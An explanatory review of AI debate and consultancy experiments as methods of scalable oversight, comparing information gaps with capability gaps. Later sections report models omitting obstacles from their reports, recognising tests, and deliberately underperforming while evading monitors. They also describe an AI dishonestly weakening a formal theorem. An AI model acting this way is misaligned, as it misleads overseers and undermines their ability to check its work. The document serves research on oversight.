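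Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to eight AI models. The five commercial models among them answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly before reading anything, probably because the facts were in their training data. This table compares the models with the 92 people in the main debate experiment.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
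|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | 11% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | 1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | 6% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | 6% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | 10% | 18% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%, is statistically significant (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's drop from 85.3% to 78.9% narrowly misses significance (p = 0.068).

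The last two columns show that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash corrected a larger share of their mistakes than people did and lost almost none of their right answers. This complicates the paper's title, which states that humans correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not. The two models improved less overall than people because they had few mistakes to correct. The shares of mistakes corrected are rough for these models, since they come from only 30 wrong answers for GPT-5.2 and 14 for Gemini 3 Flash.

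The toy model of re-solving can be adapted to show how much the starting point matters:

accuracy after debate = a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × c

If a judge starts with accuracy *a*, then loses a share *d* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, debate raises its accuracy only when *a* is below c / (c + d). At the human judges' rates, that threshold is 77%. If people had started at 85.3%, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, and changed their answers at those same rates, their accuracy would have fallen to about 81%. A judge who started at 41.3% and changed answers at Claude Sonnet 4's rates would have risen to about 47%.

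Starting points don't explain the whole difference, since Claude Sonnet 4 corrected only about half as large a share of its mistakes as people did. But a knowledgeable model's mistakes are probably on harder questions, so its correction rate might be higher on the questions that people get wrong.

The instructions may also have hurt the models' performance. The published prompt for the final verdict tells the judge to rely on its earlier belief and the debate, not on general knowledge, while the prompt for the first answer has no such restriction. A model that followed both prompts would have had less information to use for the final verdict.

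To make the models more like the human groups, the researchers also gave them beliefs. In one version, the system prompt told the judge that it believed either the true or the false general statement. This lowered the commercial models' average accuracy before the debate to roughly 50%. After debate, accuracy among judges given the false belief fell from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4 but rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

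A model that has been told to believe something false is a poor substitute for a person who doesn't know the truth, because the model still has the relevant fact. It is instructed to respond authentically from the assigned perspective but also to revise that perspective if the debate gives strong enough reasons, so it has to decide when to stop playing its role. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mixed results may reflect how models handle these conflicting instructions.

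The three small open models had a different problem. They started at 68% to 74% accuracy, which left plenty of room for improvement, but all of them became less accurate. Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. The order of the arguments had a large effect. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. More knowledge of science would not fix that, because these judges lacked the capability to weigh two short arguments reliably.

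In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o was 69.8% accurate as a judge after debate, almost the same as people. GPT-4o also played the debaters, so the only gap between judge and debaters was the debaters' access to the sources. When the researchers gave the judge the backgrounds and beliefs of the human participants, its accuracy rose to 78.5%, although some of those beliefs were false. A detailed persona evidently affects a judge differently from an instruction to believe one false statement about the topic.

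### Could the judges have looked it up?

On many of the science and technology questions, the judge seems to lack only information. For example, a news report would tell most people what kind of computer Frontier is. Carro and colleagues call the questions structurally simple and attribute their difficulty to unfamiliar content, but they did not test whether people could find the answers by searching.

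A second study by Recchia and colleagues did let people search. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Their final answers were right 74% of the time, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up.

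Ten other people did the research without seeing an AI's answer and also scored 73%. People without help were only slightly better than chance at these questions, so searching closed much of the gap. The researchers had written or altered the questions to prevent people from finding ready-made answers.

The individual scores suggest that capability mattered too. Although all ten people had the same internet access, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to measure the spread well, but some were evidently much better than others at finding the right material or using it.

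The questions also differ in how much skill they require. One of the Lojban questions can be answered with a dictionary, because it depends on which of two words means "cry" and which means "scream". A question about the law of evidence may require someone to find the right rule and then work out whether it applies. In one of the COVID-19 consultancies, the consultant cited a review of observational studies in *The Lancet* and the judge asked what an observational study was, so access to the review would not have been enough for that judge to assess it.

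Searching can also reinforce a mistake. After doing research, participants in the freelancer study were more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found evidence for any of the AI's claims, whether or not that evidence supported the conclusion. An overseer who searches after hearing the AI's answer may therefore be less objective than one who searches first.

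Judges can also know things that the model does not. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the exam questions from Bowman and colleagues' experiment and found that people did worse when their conversation with the model went beyond one turn. One explanation is that successful participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. A person and a model together could then beat either one alone without the person judging the model's arguments. This advantage would shrink as models came to know more.

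Overall, the results best fit the view that when a single fact decides the question, judges without specialist knowledge mostly lack information. Debate helped people who lacked such facts but did little for models that already had them. People were still far less accurate here than when they judged debates about hidden stories, where a program checked the quotations. Much of that difference may be due to having evidence they could trust.

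Researchers could test this by giving one group of judges a reliable page about each topic, a second group debates with checked quotations from that page, and a third group debates without sources. To see whether a capability gap remained after judges read the page, they would also need to measure how many of the questions the debating model can answer by itself. Carro and colleagues do not report this number.

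## How each gap changes the results of debate and consultancy

The table compares the main experiments. Scores are the judge's accuracy and gains are in percentage points, except in the 2026 training experiment, where they describe the model that the judge trained. "Ability" means that the judge saw the whole problem but was worse than the AI at solving it.

| Experiment | What the judge lacked | Unaided score | Debate against unaided | Debate against consultancy | Did persuasive debaters help? | Did extra rounds help? |
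|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Story | About 50% | About +34 | +10 | Unclear | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues, model judge | Story | 48% | +28 | +22 | Yes | No |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Story | 60% | +28 | +10 | Partly | Not tested |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024, hidden text | Article | Varied by judge | Better for three judges of four | Better | Yes | No |
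| Kenton and colleagues, 2024, visible text | Ability | Varied by judge | Better for one judge of four | Better | Hardly | No |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | Calculator | 81% | +5 | Much better | Unclear | No |
| Elasky and colleagues, puzzles | Ability | 63% to 76% | +16 to +18 | +11 | Not tested | No |
| Elasky and colleagues, code | Ability | 75% to 83% | 0 to +10 | +8 in one pairing, none in two | Not tested | No |
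| Kenton and colleagues, 2026, training | Ability | 73% | +2 | Not tested | Not tested | Only with a weakened judge |
| Carro and colleagues, human judges | Specialist knowledge | 49% | +10 | +9, not significant | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* | Ability and knowledge | 20% | +30 | −8 | Not tested | Not tested |

In most of these comparisons, the consultant had to defend an assigned answer. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the consultant defended its own solution, and in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution*, the judge read arguments from two consultants with opposing answers.

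Gains over the unaided judge are about 30 points when a story is hidden from the judge. When the judge can see everything, gains range from zero to 18 points, except for a 30-point gain in the last row, which has a different explanation. More persuasive debaters clearly helped only when a text was hidden from the judge.

The human experiments on QuALITY come closest to isolating the effect of hiding the text. Debate greatly helped judges who could not see the story, but did not help those who could skim it. According to Arnesen and colleagues, Michael and colleagues gave three possible reasons for the difference: their judges could not read the story, could prolong the debate, and could question the debaters. Khan and colleagues later found that questions made no difference to accuracy and that model judges did best after one or two rounds. The hidden story is therefore the most likely reason,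 although the two sets of experiments also used different people.

### Room for improvement

Debate has plenty of room to raise the judge's score when there is an information gap, because a judge who cannot see the story has to guess, and the unaided score falls towards 50%. There may be less room with a capability gap, since the judge can see the problem and may already solve much of it unaided.

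One way to allow for this is to measure the share of the unaided judge's errors that debate removed. Debate cut the error rate of Khan and colleagues' model judge from 52% to 24%, a reduction of 54%. It cut the Gemini judge's error rate on visible puzzles from 24% to 8%, a reduction of 66%. By this measure, the puzzle debates did at least as well as the story debates, even though the raw gain was little more than half as large. Debate still looks less effective on most of the other visible tasks, so room for improvement explains only part of the difference.

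A stronger judge can make debate look more useful when the text is hidden and less useful when the problem is visible. A stronger judge still can't answer questions about a story it has never seen, but it can make better use of a debate. Khan and colleagues found that with a stronger judge, debate closed more of the gap between the unaided and fully informed judges, while consultancy closed less. When the problem is visible, a stronger judge also does better without the debate. Elasky and colleagues found that debate's lead over consultancy on code shrank from 14 points to 3 when they used a stronger judge.

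### Quotations and steps in a proof

If debaters know something the judge does not, they need to show it in a way the judge can trust. *AI safety via debate* (2018), in which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method, gives the example of a coin flip. If the judge never sees the coin, arguing about whether it landed heads or tails won't help.

The paper also describes a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. They can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel to the judge, guaranteed to be genuine. If one player says a certain spot is the cat's green eye, the other can reveal that pixel to show that the claim is false. A player who doesn't do so in effect concedes the point. A reliable check can therefore keep many claims honest even if the players rarely use it. The researchers played the game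 only informally, but found it very hard to lie successfully.

Verified quotations work similarly for stories. The judge can trust that the words are genuine and usually needs only ordinary reading skills to see why they matter. But Khan and colleagues' model judges sometimes believed quotations that the program had marked as unverified, despite their instructions.

A judge can read a step in a proof without being able to tell whether it is valid. In the nine-task comparison, judges often read a correct objection to a logical error and still chose the wrong answer. Long arguments are even harder to judge. Michael and colleagues describe earlier debates at OpenAI in which people argued about simple but counterintuitive physics questions without quoted evidence. Those debates revealed the obfuscated arguments problem, in which, as Arnesen and colleagues explain, a debater with the wrong answer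 could build a long, complicated argument to which the opponent had no short, simple reply. A mistaken claim about a story is easier to answer if one passage contradicts it.

Some visible problems do come with evidence that is easy to check. For example, a critic can point to a worked example in an ARC puzzle that the proposed rule gets wrong. This may be one reason the puzzles produced the largest gains in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. Success on puzzles may therefore not carry over to proofs whose steps the judge can't check.

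### What a consultant can hide

When only the consultant has read the story, it can leave out the passage that would refute its answer. The judge can partly make up for this by questioning the consultant carefully. Khan and colleagues found that model judges became more accurate as consultancies went on, because consultants with wrong answers became less convincing. More rounds did not help in debate, where the opponent could present the missing passage at the start.

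They also asked a model judge for several verdicts on the same transcript and took the majority. This raised accuracy by four points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Voting can cancel out random mistakes, but if the transcript contains only evidence for the wrong answer, the judge will tend to make the same mistake each time.

A consultant can influence where the judge looks, even when the judge can see the whole problem and no evidence can be removed. In the puzzle experiments, judges who approved wrong solutions had usually tested them only against the rule the proposer suggested. An opponent helps by supplying missing facts when the text is hidden from the judge, and by pointing out a neglected part of the problem when the judge can see it all.

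Debate beats assigned consultancy on visible tasks too, so withholding evidence can't fully explain its advantage. Assigned consultancy also gives the judge only one side of the case, whereas double consultancy presents both independently. Arnesen and colleagues found that double consultancy came within two points of debate on hidden stories. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution*, it beat debate by eight points on visible questions. In both settings, most or all of debate's advantage over assigned consultancy came from the judge hearing two sides rather than from the sides answering each other.

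Consultancy also matters beyond its use as a comparison for debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. If the model has read documents that the person hasn't, the person faces the same risk of missing evidence as the judge.

### Dependence on the debaters

Kenton and colleagues suggest that debaters' skill matters more when the text is hidden, because the judge then relies on them for information. To see how large this effect could be in the toy model of re-solving, suppose better debaters make the judge ten points more accurate on the questions it can't solve alone. Overall accuracy rises by ten points if the judge can solve none of the questions alone, but by only one point if it can solve 90% of them.

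Skilled debaters are useful only if the judge both depends on them and can recognise a good argument. Khan and colleagues found that debaters' Elo ratings varied more under stronger judges than under weaker ones, and that stronger judges were more accurate with debaters of every strength. A judge may also reward the wrong qualities. When debaters were asked to write 100, 200 or 300 words, GPT-4-Turbo tended to favour the longer arguments, so the researchers imposed strict word limits in the main experiments.

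Making the AIs more persuasive helps the judge only if it helps the right answer more than the wrong one. On QuALITY, this happened in debate but not in consultancy. Experiments with images can test the effect more directly because researchers can control exactly how hard the AIs try to win.

### Judging an image from a few pixels

The first debate experiment, in *AI safety via debate*, had an information gap and no written arguments. The researchers wanted to study debaters with better abilities than the judge, but existing systems were mostly weaker than people, so they gave the debaters more information than the judge instead. OpenAI's 2018 blog post about the paper, also titled *AI safety via debate*, explains that each revealed pixel stands for one point in a discussion.

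The images were handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One named the correct digit, the other named a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. A search program played both sides and could query the judge freely, so the debaters were close to ideal.

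| | Four pixels | Six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar may change its answer | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar must commit to an answer | 85.2% | 88.9% |

Honest debaters therefore had a clear advantage. But making the liar commit to one answer in advance accounted for about half of the gain with six pixels and more than two thirds with four. Without that rule, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The experiment did not include a consultant, so it can't show whether an opponent was necessary.

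A 2026 rerun added consultancy and varied how hard the AIs optimised. It used digits, pictures of clothing and colour photographs, plus a version of each set altered to remove simple statistical clues. The researchers divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four. In consultancy, one AI chose a label and all four cells. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four cells to make the first AI's label look less likely.

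To vary the pressure, the researchers had the AIs choose at random from a larger or smaller group of their best moves. At one extreme the AIs picked cells at random, and at the other they always made the best move. The next table shows how often the first AI chose the correct label when the judge had learned only from random cells. The debate figures are for games in which the AIs took turns picking single cells.

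| Images | Random cells | Consultancy, full optimisation | Debate, full optimisation | Classifier that sees the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

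As the consultant optimised harder, it found unusual sets of cells that made a wrong label look right. Debate mostly prevented this, because the opponent controlled half of the cells. Khan and colleagues similarly found that, in consultancy, more persuasive AIs made the judge less accurate.

However, even at the best level of optimisation, debate beat random cells by less than three points on every set of images. With random cells, the first AI picks the label that the judge would favour on average across all 58,905 possible sets of four cells, which cancels out many of the judge's mistakes. The opponent in debate mainly stopped the first AI from exploiting the judge and did little to help the judge learn more.

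Debate's advantage over consultancy largely disappeared when the researchers trained the judge on the games it would judge and told it which label the first AI had chosen. On digits, consultancy then reached 94.4%. Debates reached 93.3% to 94.1% when each AI revealed its two cells together, but only 88% to 89% when the AIs alternated single cells. The trained judge usually accepted the AI's label, but it had learned enough about misleading evidence that lying was a poor strategy for the AI.

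Some of debate's lead over consultancy on hidden stories may therefore come from judges who don't allow for a consultant's selective use of evidence. Arnesen and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their less agreeable judge did not become less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. But random evidence works unusually well for images, because a few random patches often give some idea of what a picture shows. A few random lines from a book will rarely answer a question about its plot.

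The rerun paper also argues that a judge with unlimited reasoning power who sees only part of the information would need only evidence, because it could work out the arguments itself. Arguments should matter more to a judge who has the evidence but can't fully analyse it. In a small test, the AIs could attach a two-valued signal to each cell, and accuracy barely changed. Khan and colleagues had similarly found that quotations worked better without arguments. Hidden-text experiments may therefore be a poor way to test whether AI arguments can make up for a judge's weaker reasoning.

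### When the judge is far out of its depth

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tests judges that can see the question but have little chance of answering it. It uses 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers to an expert-level multiple-choice question and exactly one was right. The judges in the main experiment were two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

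In debate, each model defended its answer for up to five turns. In disagreement resolution, the alternative, the two models worked together to find the premise or step that caused their disagreement (the crux). After each turn, either model could adopt the other's answer, and the discussion ended if they agreed.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaided judge | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
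| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always choosing the more accurate consultant's answer | 64.6% |

Debate's 30-point gain over the unaided judge is misleading. The unaided judge had to choose from all the options, while the debates narrowed the choice to two, one of them correct. Guessing at random between those two would have scored 50%, so on average the judges learned nothing useful from the arguments.

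The results behind this average varied somewhat. Gemma 3 4B scored between 41% and 52% in all six combinations of question set and debaters, so it was never much better than chance. GPT-4o mini scored 64% and 69% on GPQA's science questions. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, it scored only 35% and 33%, so it sided with the debater defending the wrong answer about twice as often as with the one defending the right answer.

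Disagreement resolution did better because it left the judge with little to decide. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini accepted their shared answer 605 of 607 times. The improvement therefore came mainly from the models correcting each other. The paper assumes that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. If they agreed on a false answer, whether by mistake or on purpose, this judge would almost never catch it.

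To test whether the judge's strength mattered, the researchers added GPT-4 as a judge for one pair of models and ranked the judges on each set of questions by their unaided scores. With the weakest judges, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average. With the two stronger groups, debate won by 3.7 and 2.8 points. More capable judges can learn from hearing the models argue, but a judge who can't follow the arguments does better when the models settle the dispute themselves.

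This ranking is shaky because many of the unaided scores were close to chance. On GPQA, for example, Gemma 3 4B ranked above GPT-4o mini by two questions out of 126. But the finding is consistent with the nine-task comparison, in which Gemma 7B seemed too weak to benefit from debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 did better without it on questions where the judge could see the whole problem. On such questions, debate may work best for a judge who can follow the arguments but can't reliably find the answer alone. When the text is hidden, debate can help even an excellent judge, who still needs the missing information.

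### Other differences between the experiments

The experiments differ in several ways besides the type of gap. Elasky and colleagues do not try to fully reconcile their results with earlier ones, because the methods, tasks and judges were too different. Any of the following could make hidden-text experiments look better or worse than visible ones:

- **Model generation.** The main story experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, while the most successful visible experiments used models from late 2025 and 2026. Newer debaters may find better evidence, and newer judges may follow arguments that older ones couldn't.
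- **Assigned or chosen sides.** Assigned consultancy is easier to beat than open consultancy, and a critic who is free to agree gives the judge different information from a debater who must attack.
- **Saturated tasks.** Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks they considered were either too easy or had unreliable answers.
- **Model family.** Judges may prefer writing that resembles their own. *inference only debate experiments using math problems*, the 2024 replication on grade-school mathematics, found some evidence of this, while Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign of it in their tournament. The effect should largely cancel out when two copies of a model debate, but it could make a judge too trusting of a single consultant from its own family.
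- **Metrics.** Some experiments report the judge's accuracy, some report macro-F1, and some report the accuracy of a trained model. These scores are not directly comparable.

Carro and colleagues created a capability gap in several ways at once so that their result would not depend on one narrow definition of the gap. But this makes it harder to tell which difference between judge and debater caused the result.

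The 2024 comparison by Kenton and colleagues avoids some of these problems because it used the same models and mostly the same procedures with and without a hidden text. The questions still differed between the two conditions, except in the two versions of GPQA, where the debaters' material differed instead.

### Separating the two gaps

A better experiment would use the same questions while varying both the judge's access to a text and the judge's ability. The questions should require finding information and reasoning about it, such as working out from a long contract how much a supplier owes after two late deliveries. The debaters would always have the text and be able to use verified quotations.

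| | Strong judge | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| Contract hidden | Information gap | Both gaps |
| Contract shown | No gap | Capability gap |

The strong judge would be the same model as the debaters. Researchers could generate each debate once and show the same transcript to all four judges, without telling the debaters who would read it. Differences between the rows would then come only from the judge's access to the contract. Each judge would also answer unaided, after open consultancy, and after double consultancy. Before starting, the researchers would need to confirm that the weak judge does clearly worse than the strong one when both have the contract.

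The pattern of gains over the unaided judge would show what debate contributes:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Debate helps both judges only when the contract is hidden | It mainly delivers evidence, so success with hidden texts says little about capability gaps |
| Debate helps the weak judge in both rows | It also helps with reasoning, and some earlier visible tasks may have been too easy |
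| Debate helps the strong judge when the contract is hidden but never helps the weak one | A judge needs a minimum level of ability to use a debate |
| Debate makes the weak judge less accurate when the contract is shown | Persuasive wrong arguments do more harm than correct arguments do good |

A fifth condition could show the judges only the quotations. If judges who couldn't see the contract did as well with the quotations as with the full debate, the debaters' arguments would have added nothing. If the weak judge could read the contract and still did better with the arguments than without them, that would be good evidence that debate can help across a capability gap.

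The experiment would need more questions than most earlier ones because it compares two gains instead of two scores. If accuracy is around 75% and the conditions are independent, a ten-point difference between the gains reaches two standard errors with about 300 questions per condition. Using the same questions in every condition should reduce that number. Adding a judge of intermediate ability would also help, because a weak judge could show no gain on visible problems if it can't follow the debate, and a strong judge could show none if it doesn't need the debate.

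## Which gap would overseers of superhuman AI face?

Overseers of superhuman AI would probably face both gaps, in proportions that depend on what they had to judge. Deciding whether a proof or a design is correct mostly takes ability, while deciding what an AI did during a long task, or why, mostly takes facts that the AI has and the overseer lacks. In nearly all debate experiments so far, judges decide whether an answer is right, so the results are better evidence about the first kind of judgment than the second, even when a text is hidden from the judge.

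### The case for a capability gap

Kenton and colleagues argued in 2024 that hiding a story from the judge limits the judge "artificially". They expected the lasting differences between people and superhuman AI to include mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and wanted experiments to use those kinds of gaps. Khan and colleagues, who got their best results by hiding stories from the judge, saw the same change as the next step for their own work.

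A developer can usually close an information gap by giving the judge the missing document, whereas a capability gap will grow as models improve. This makes the argument stronger than a complaint that the tasks are artificial.

A mathematical result from November 2026 shows a gap that no document could have closed. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture had been open since the late 2000s. It is about polynomials whose inputs are bits (each 0 or 1) and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

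f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping bit 4 always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Bits 1 and 2 each have an influence of 0.02, and bit 3 has 0.01. The conjecture was that every such polynomial has a fairly influential bit. Under the conjecture, if the polynomial has variance *v* and no term multiplies more than *d* bits, some bit's influence is at least a fixed power of *v/d*, however many bits there are.

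The conjecture matters for quantum computing because a quantum computer's probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of this kind. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can estimate that probability by reading the most influential bit, then the next, until the remaining bits hardly matter. So a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

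The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a research system running a non-public Anthropic model, which had a complete proof on the third day. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof and was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. He had known the problem for about 17 years and could read the whole proof, so he did not lack information in any ordinary sense.

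This gap was mainly in finding the proof, though. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found one given some more years. Four researchers who had recently settled a special case understood the AI's proof and wrote an exposition that was online within days of the announcement, so specialists could still check a proof they hadn't managed to find. A superhuman system might produce work that no specialist could follow, and this example can't show how oversight would work in that case.

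### What a proof checker settles

Aaronson believed the proof before he understood it because other experts had understood it and because Lean, a program that checks proofs, had certified it. A proof for Lean has to spell out every inference in a formal language, and the program confirms that each one follows from accepted axioms and earlier results. If Lean accepts a proof, an invalid step is extremely unlikely, even if nobody has read the proof, so an overseer can rely on Lean's check without any mathematical talent.

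The overseer still has to know that the formal theorem is the one people wanted. The conjecture is hard mostly because of the words "however many bits there are". A standard result shows that in any polynomial of *n* bits, some bit has an influence of at least 4*v/n*, but this bound shrinks as *n* grows, so it is useless for the quantum question. If an AI had carelessly or dishonestly let the bound in the formal statement depend on *n*, Lean would also have accepted a proof of that easier theorem. To check for this, someone who knows the subject has to read the definitions and the final statement, which are much shorter than the proof.

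A certificate also doesn't establish what the theorem implies. The proof was correct, but Pedro Domingos, a professor of computer science, drew the wrong conclusion from it. After the announcement, he wrote on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem excludes one type of speedup, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist, and doesn't affect Shor's method for factoring numbers, the best-known quantum algorithm.

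Most work that needs overseeing has no formal statement. No program can certify that a clinical trial is well designed or that a company should follow an AI's advice. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof is therefore an unusually favourable case. The AI was far better than the overseers at finding the answer, but they could reliably check the steps. When overseers can't check the steps reliably, they must depend on other people or other AIs.

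### The case for an information gap

Developers can't always give the overseer the missing information, because sometimes only the AI has it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in two tests they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

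A user needs no special skill to see why a missing file matters, so one honest sentence in the model's report would close the gap. Without it, even a brilliant reader may have no reason to suspect anything. In the QuALITY experiments, a strong judge who hasn't read the story is in the same position. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests that developers can close some information gaps by asking the model to disclose the information. But the overseer then depends on the model to follow the instructions.

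OpenAI found that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its other alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that this is reassuring. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading over time. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an evaluator who doesn't know whether it suspected one could misinterpret the whole result.

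Developers can read some of a model's thinking because current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, but this written reasoning may be incomplete. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed the model to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught.

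OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions overall. It found no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, so it thinks the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. But the model may already be able to do a good deal with little written reasoning. The publication Transformer reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found the model could solve, without writing anything down, mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour.

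An AI's unseen reasoning is missing information for some questions but not for others. A judge can assess whether a proof is valid without knowing how the AI arrived at it, so any difficulty in doing so is due to a capability gap. But if the judge has to decide whether a model failed a test on purpose, the model's reasoning is the evidence. An overseer who could answer every question on the test correctly might still not know whether the model's low score was deliberate.

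Some of the information a model uses has no written form. Suppose a model correctly rates one of two drug candidates as more likely to damage the liver, because of patterns across thousands of compounds that no chemist has described. Those patterns are stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted, and nobody can look them up there. The overseer lacks information, but the only way to get it may be to learn the same patterns, which would take a great deal of capability.

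Debate's success on hidden stories does not carry over to all of these cases. Both debaters in those experiments had read the story, but a second AI does not automatically have access to the first one's unwritten reasoning. Even a copy of the same model has only the same weights, without access to what happened inside the first one during the task. It can point out that a score looks suspiciously low, but it can't supply a quotation that would settle the question. OpenAI concludes from its own results that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its written reasoning, and debate alone would not provide them.

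### Records that nobody has time to read

In many cases the overseer may have the evidence but no time to read it. Suppose a team of agents leaves a record of five million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 333 hours to read it, or more than eight working weeks, compared with about 20 minutes for a QuALITY story. Although the record closes the information gap in principle, in practice the overseer reads a summary that an AI probably wrote.

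To compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex. A person who spent ten minutes on each task would need 9,000 hours, or about four and a half working years. OpenAI instead counted flags for seriously misaligned behaviour, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors for misalignment whenever customers use the model with tools. People can investigate the cases a monitor flags, but they will seldom see the ones it misses.

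For this kind of overseer, hidden-story experiments are more realistic than their critics say. If an agent does not mention a missing file, a second AI can search the record for the failed command and quote it. A simple program can then confirm that the quoted line is in the record, so the judge needs to read only a few lines. QuALITY debates work the same way, except that the story is hidden from the judge, while nobody has hidden the agent's record.

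But the judge must also understand the quoted line. Suppose the record shows that a program's tests finished with "0 tests collected, 0 failures". A programmer will see that no tests ran. A non-programmer may take it for a perfect result, especially if the first AI describes it as one. An overseer who misreads it this way has an information gap until somebody finds the line and a capability gap afterwards. In the experiment with the supplier's contract, the weak judge who cannot see the contract comes closest to this position.

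A very long record might also make debates harder to judge. A debater defending the wrong account has more passages to choose from, and some will look damning or reassuring out of context. The stories in Khan and colleagues' experiments were about a thousandth as long, so their results don't show how well judges would cope with quotations from a record that long.

### The judge that debate theory assumes

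The theory behind debate is about a capability gap. In the model that Irving, Christiano and Amodei analysed in 2018, the judge sees the whole question but has only limited computation.

"AI safety via debate" describes the benefit of debate in terms of computational complexity, which sorts questions by the resources needed to answer them. A judge working alone can answer questions in P, for which the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A single AI that offers evidence extends this to NP, which contains questions whose answers may be hard to find but are quick to check, as with a completed sudoku. With two AIs debating perfectly, the same judge can get correct answers to any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time. Most researchers believe that PSPACE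 is much larger than NP.

A board game shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win from a certain position within 40 moves. The judge knows the rules and can tell who has won a finished game, but could never examine every continuation. One AI claims that White can win and plays White, while the other plays Black. If the claim is true, White can win whatever Black does, and if it is false, Black can prevent the win. So if both AIs play perfectly, the result of one game answers the question, and the judge only has to look at the final position.

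Arguments in words are supposed to work the same way. One AI makes a claim and gives reasons for it, the other attacks the weakest reason, and they continue until they disagree about something simple enough for the judge to decide. The judge never sees most of the possible argument, but either AI could have brought up any part of it.

Kenton and colleagues therefore think that experiments with hidden information can't fully test the advantages that theory predicts. They are right about the theory, but it may not describe an overseer's whole situation. It guarantees nothing if the answer depends on an event that only one of the AIs witnessed.

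The result also assumes perfect players, and perfect play may require more computation than any real AI has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduces this demand with protocols in which the honest AI can win with a manageable amount of work, even if its opponent can do vastly more. The protocols still have trouble when an argument contains a mistake that the honest AI can't find.

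### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

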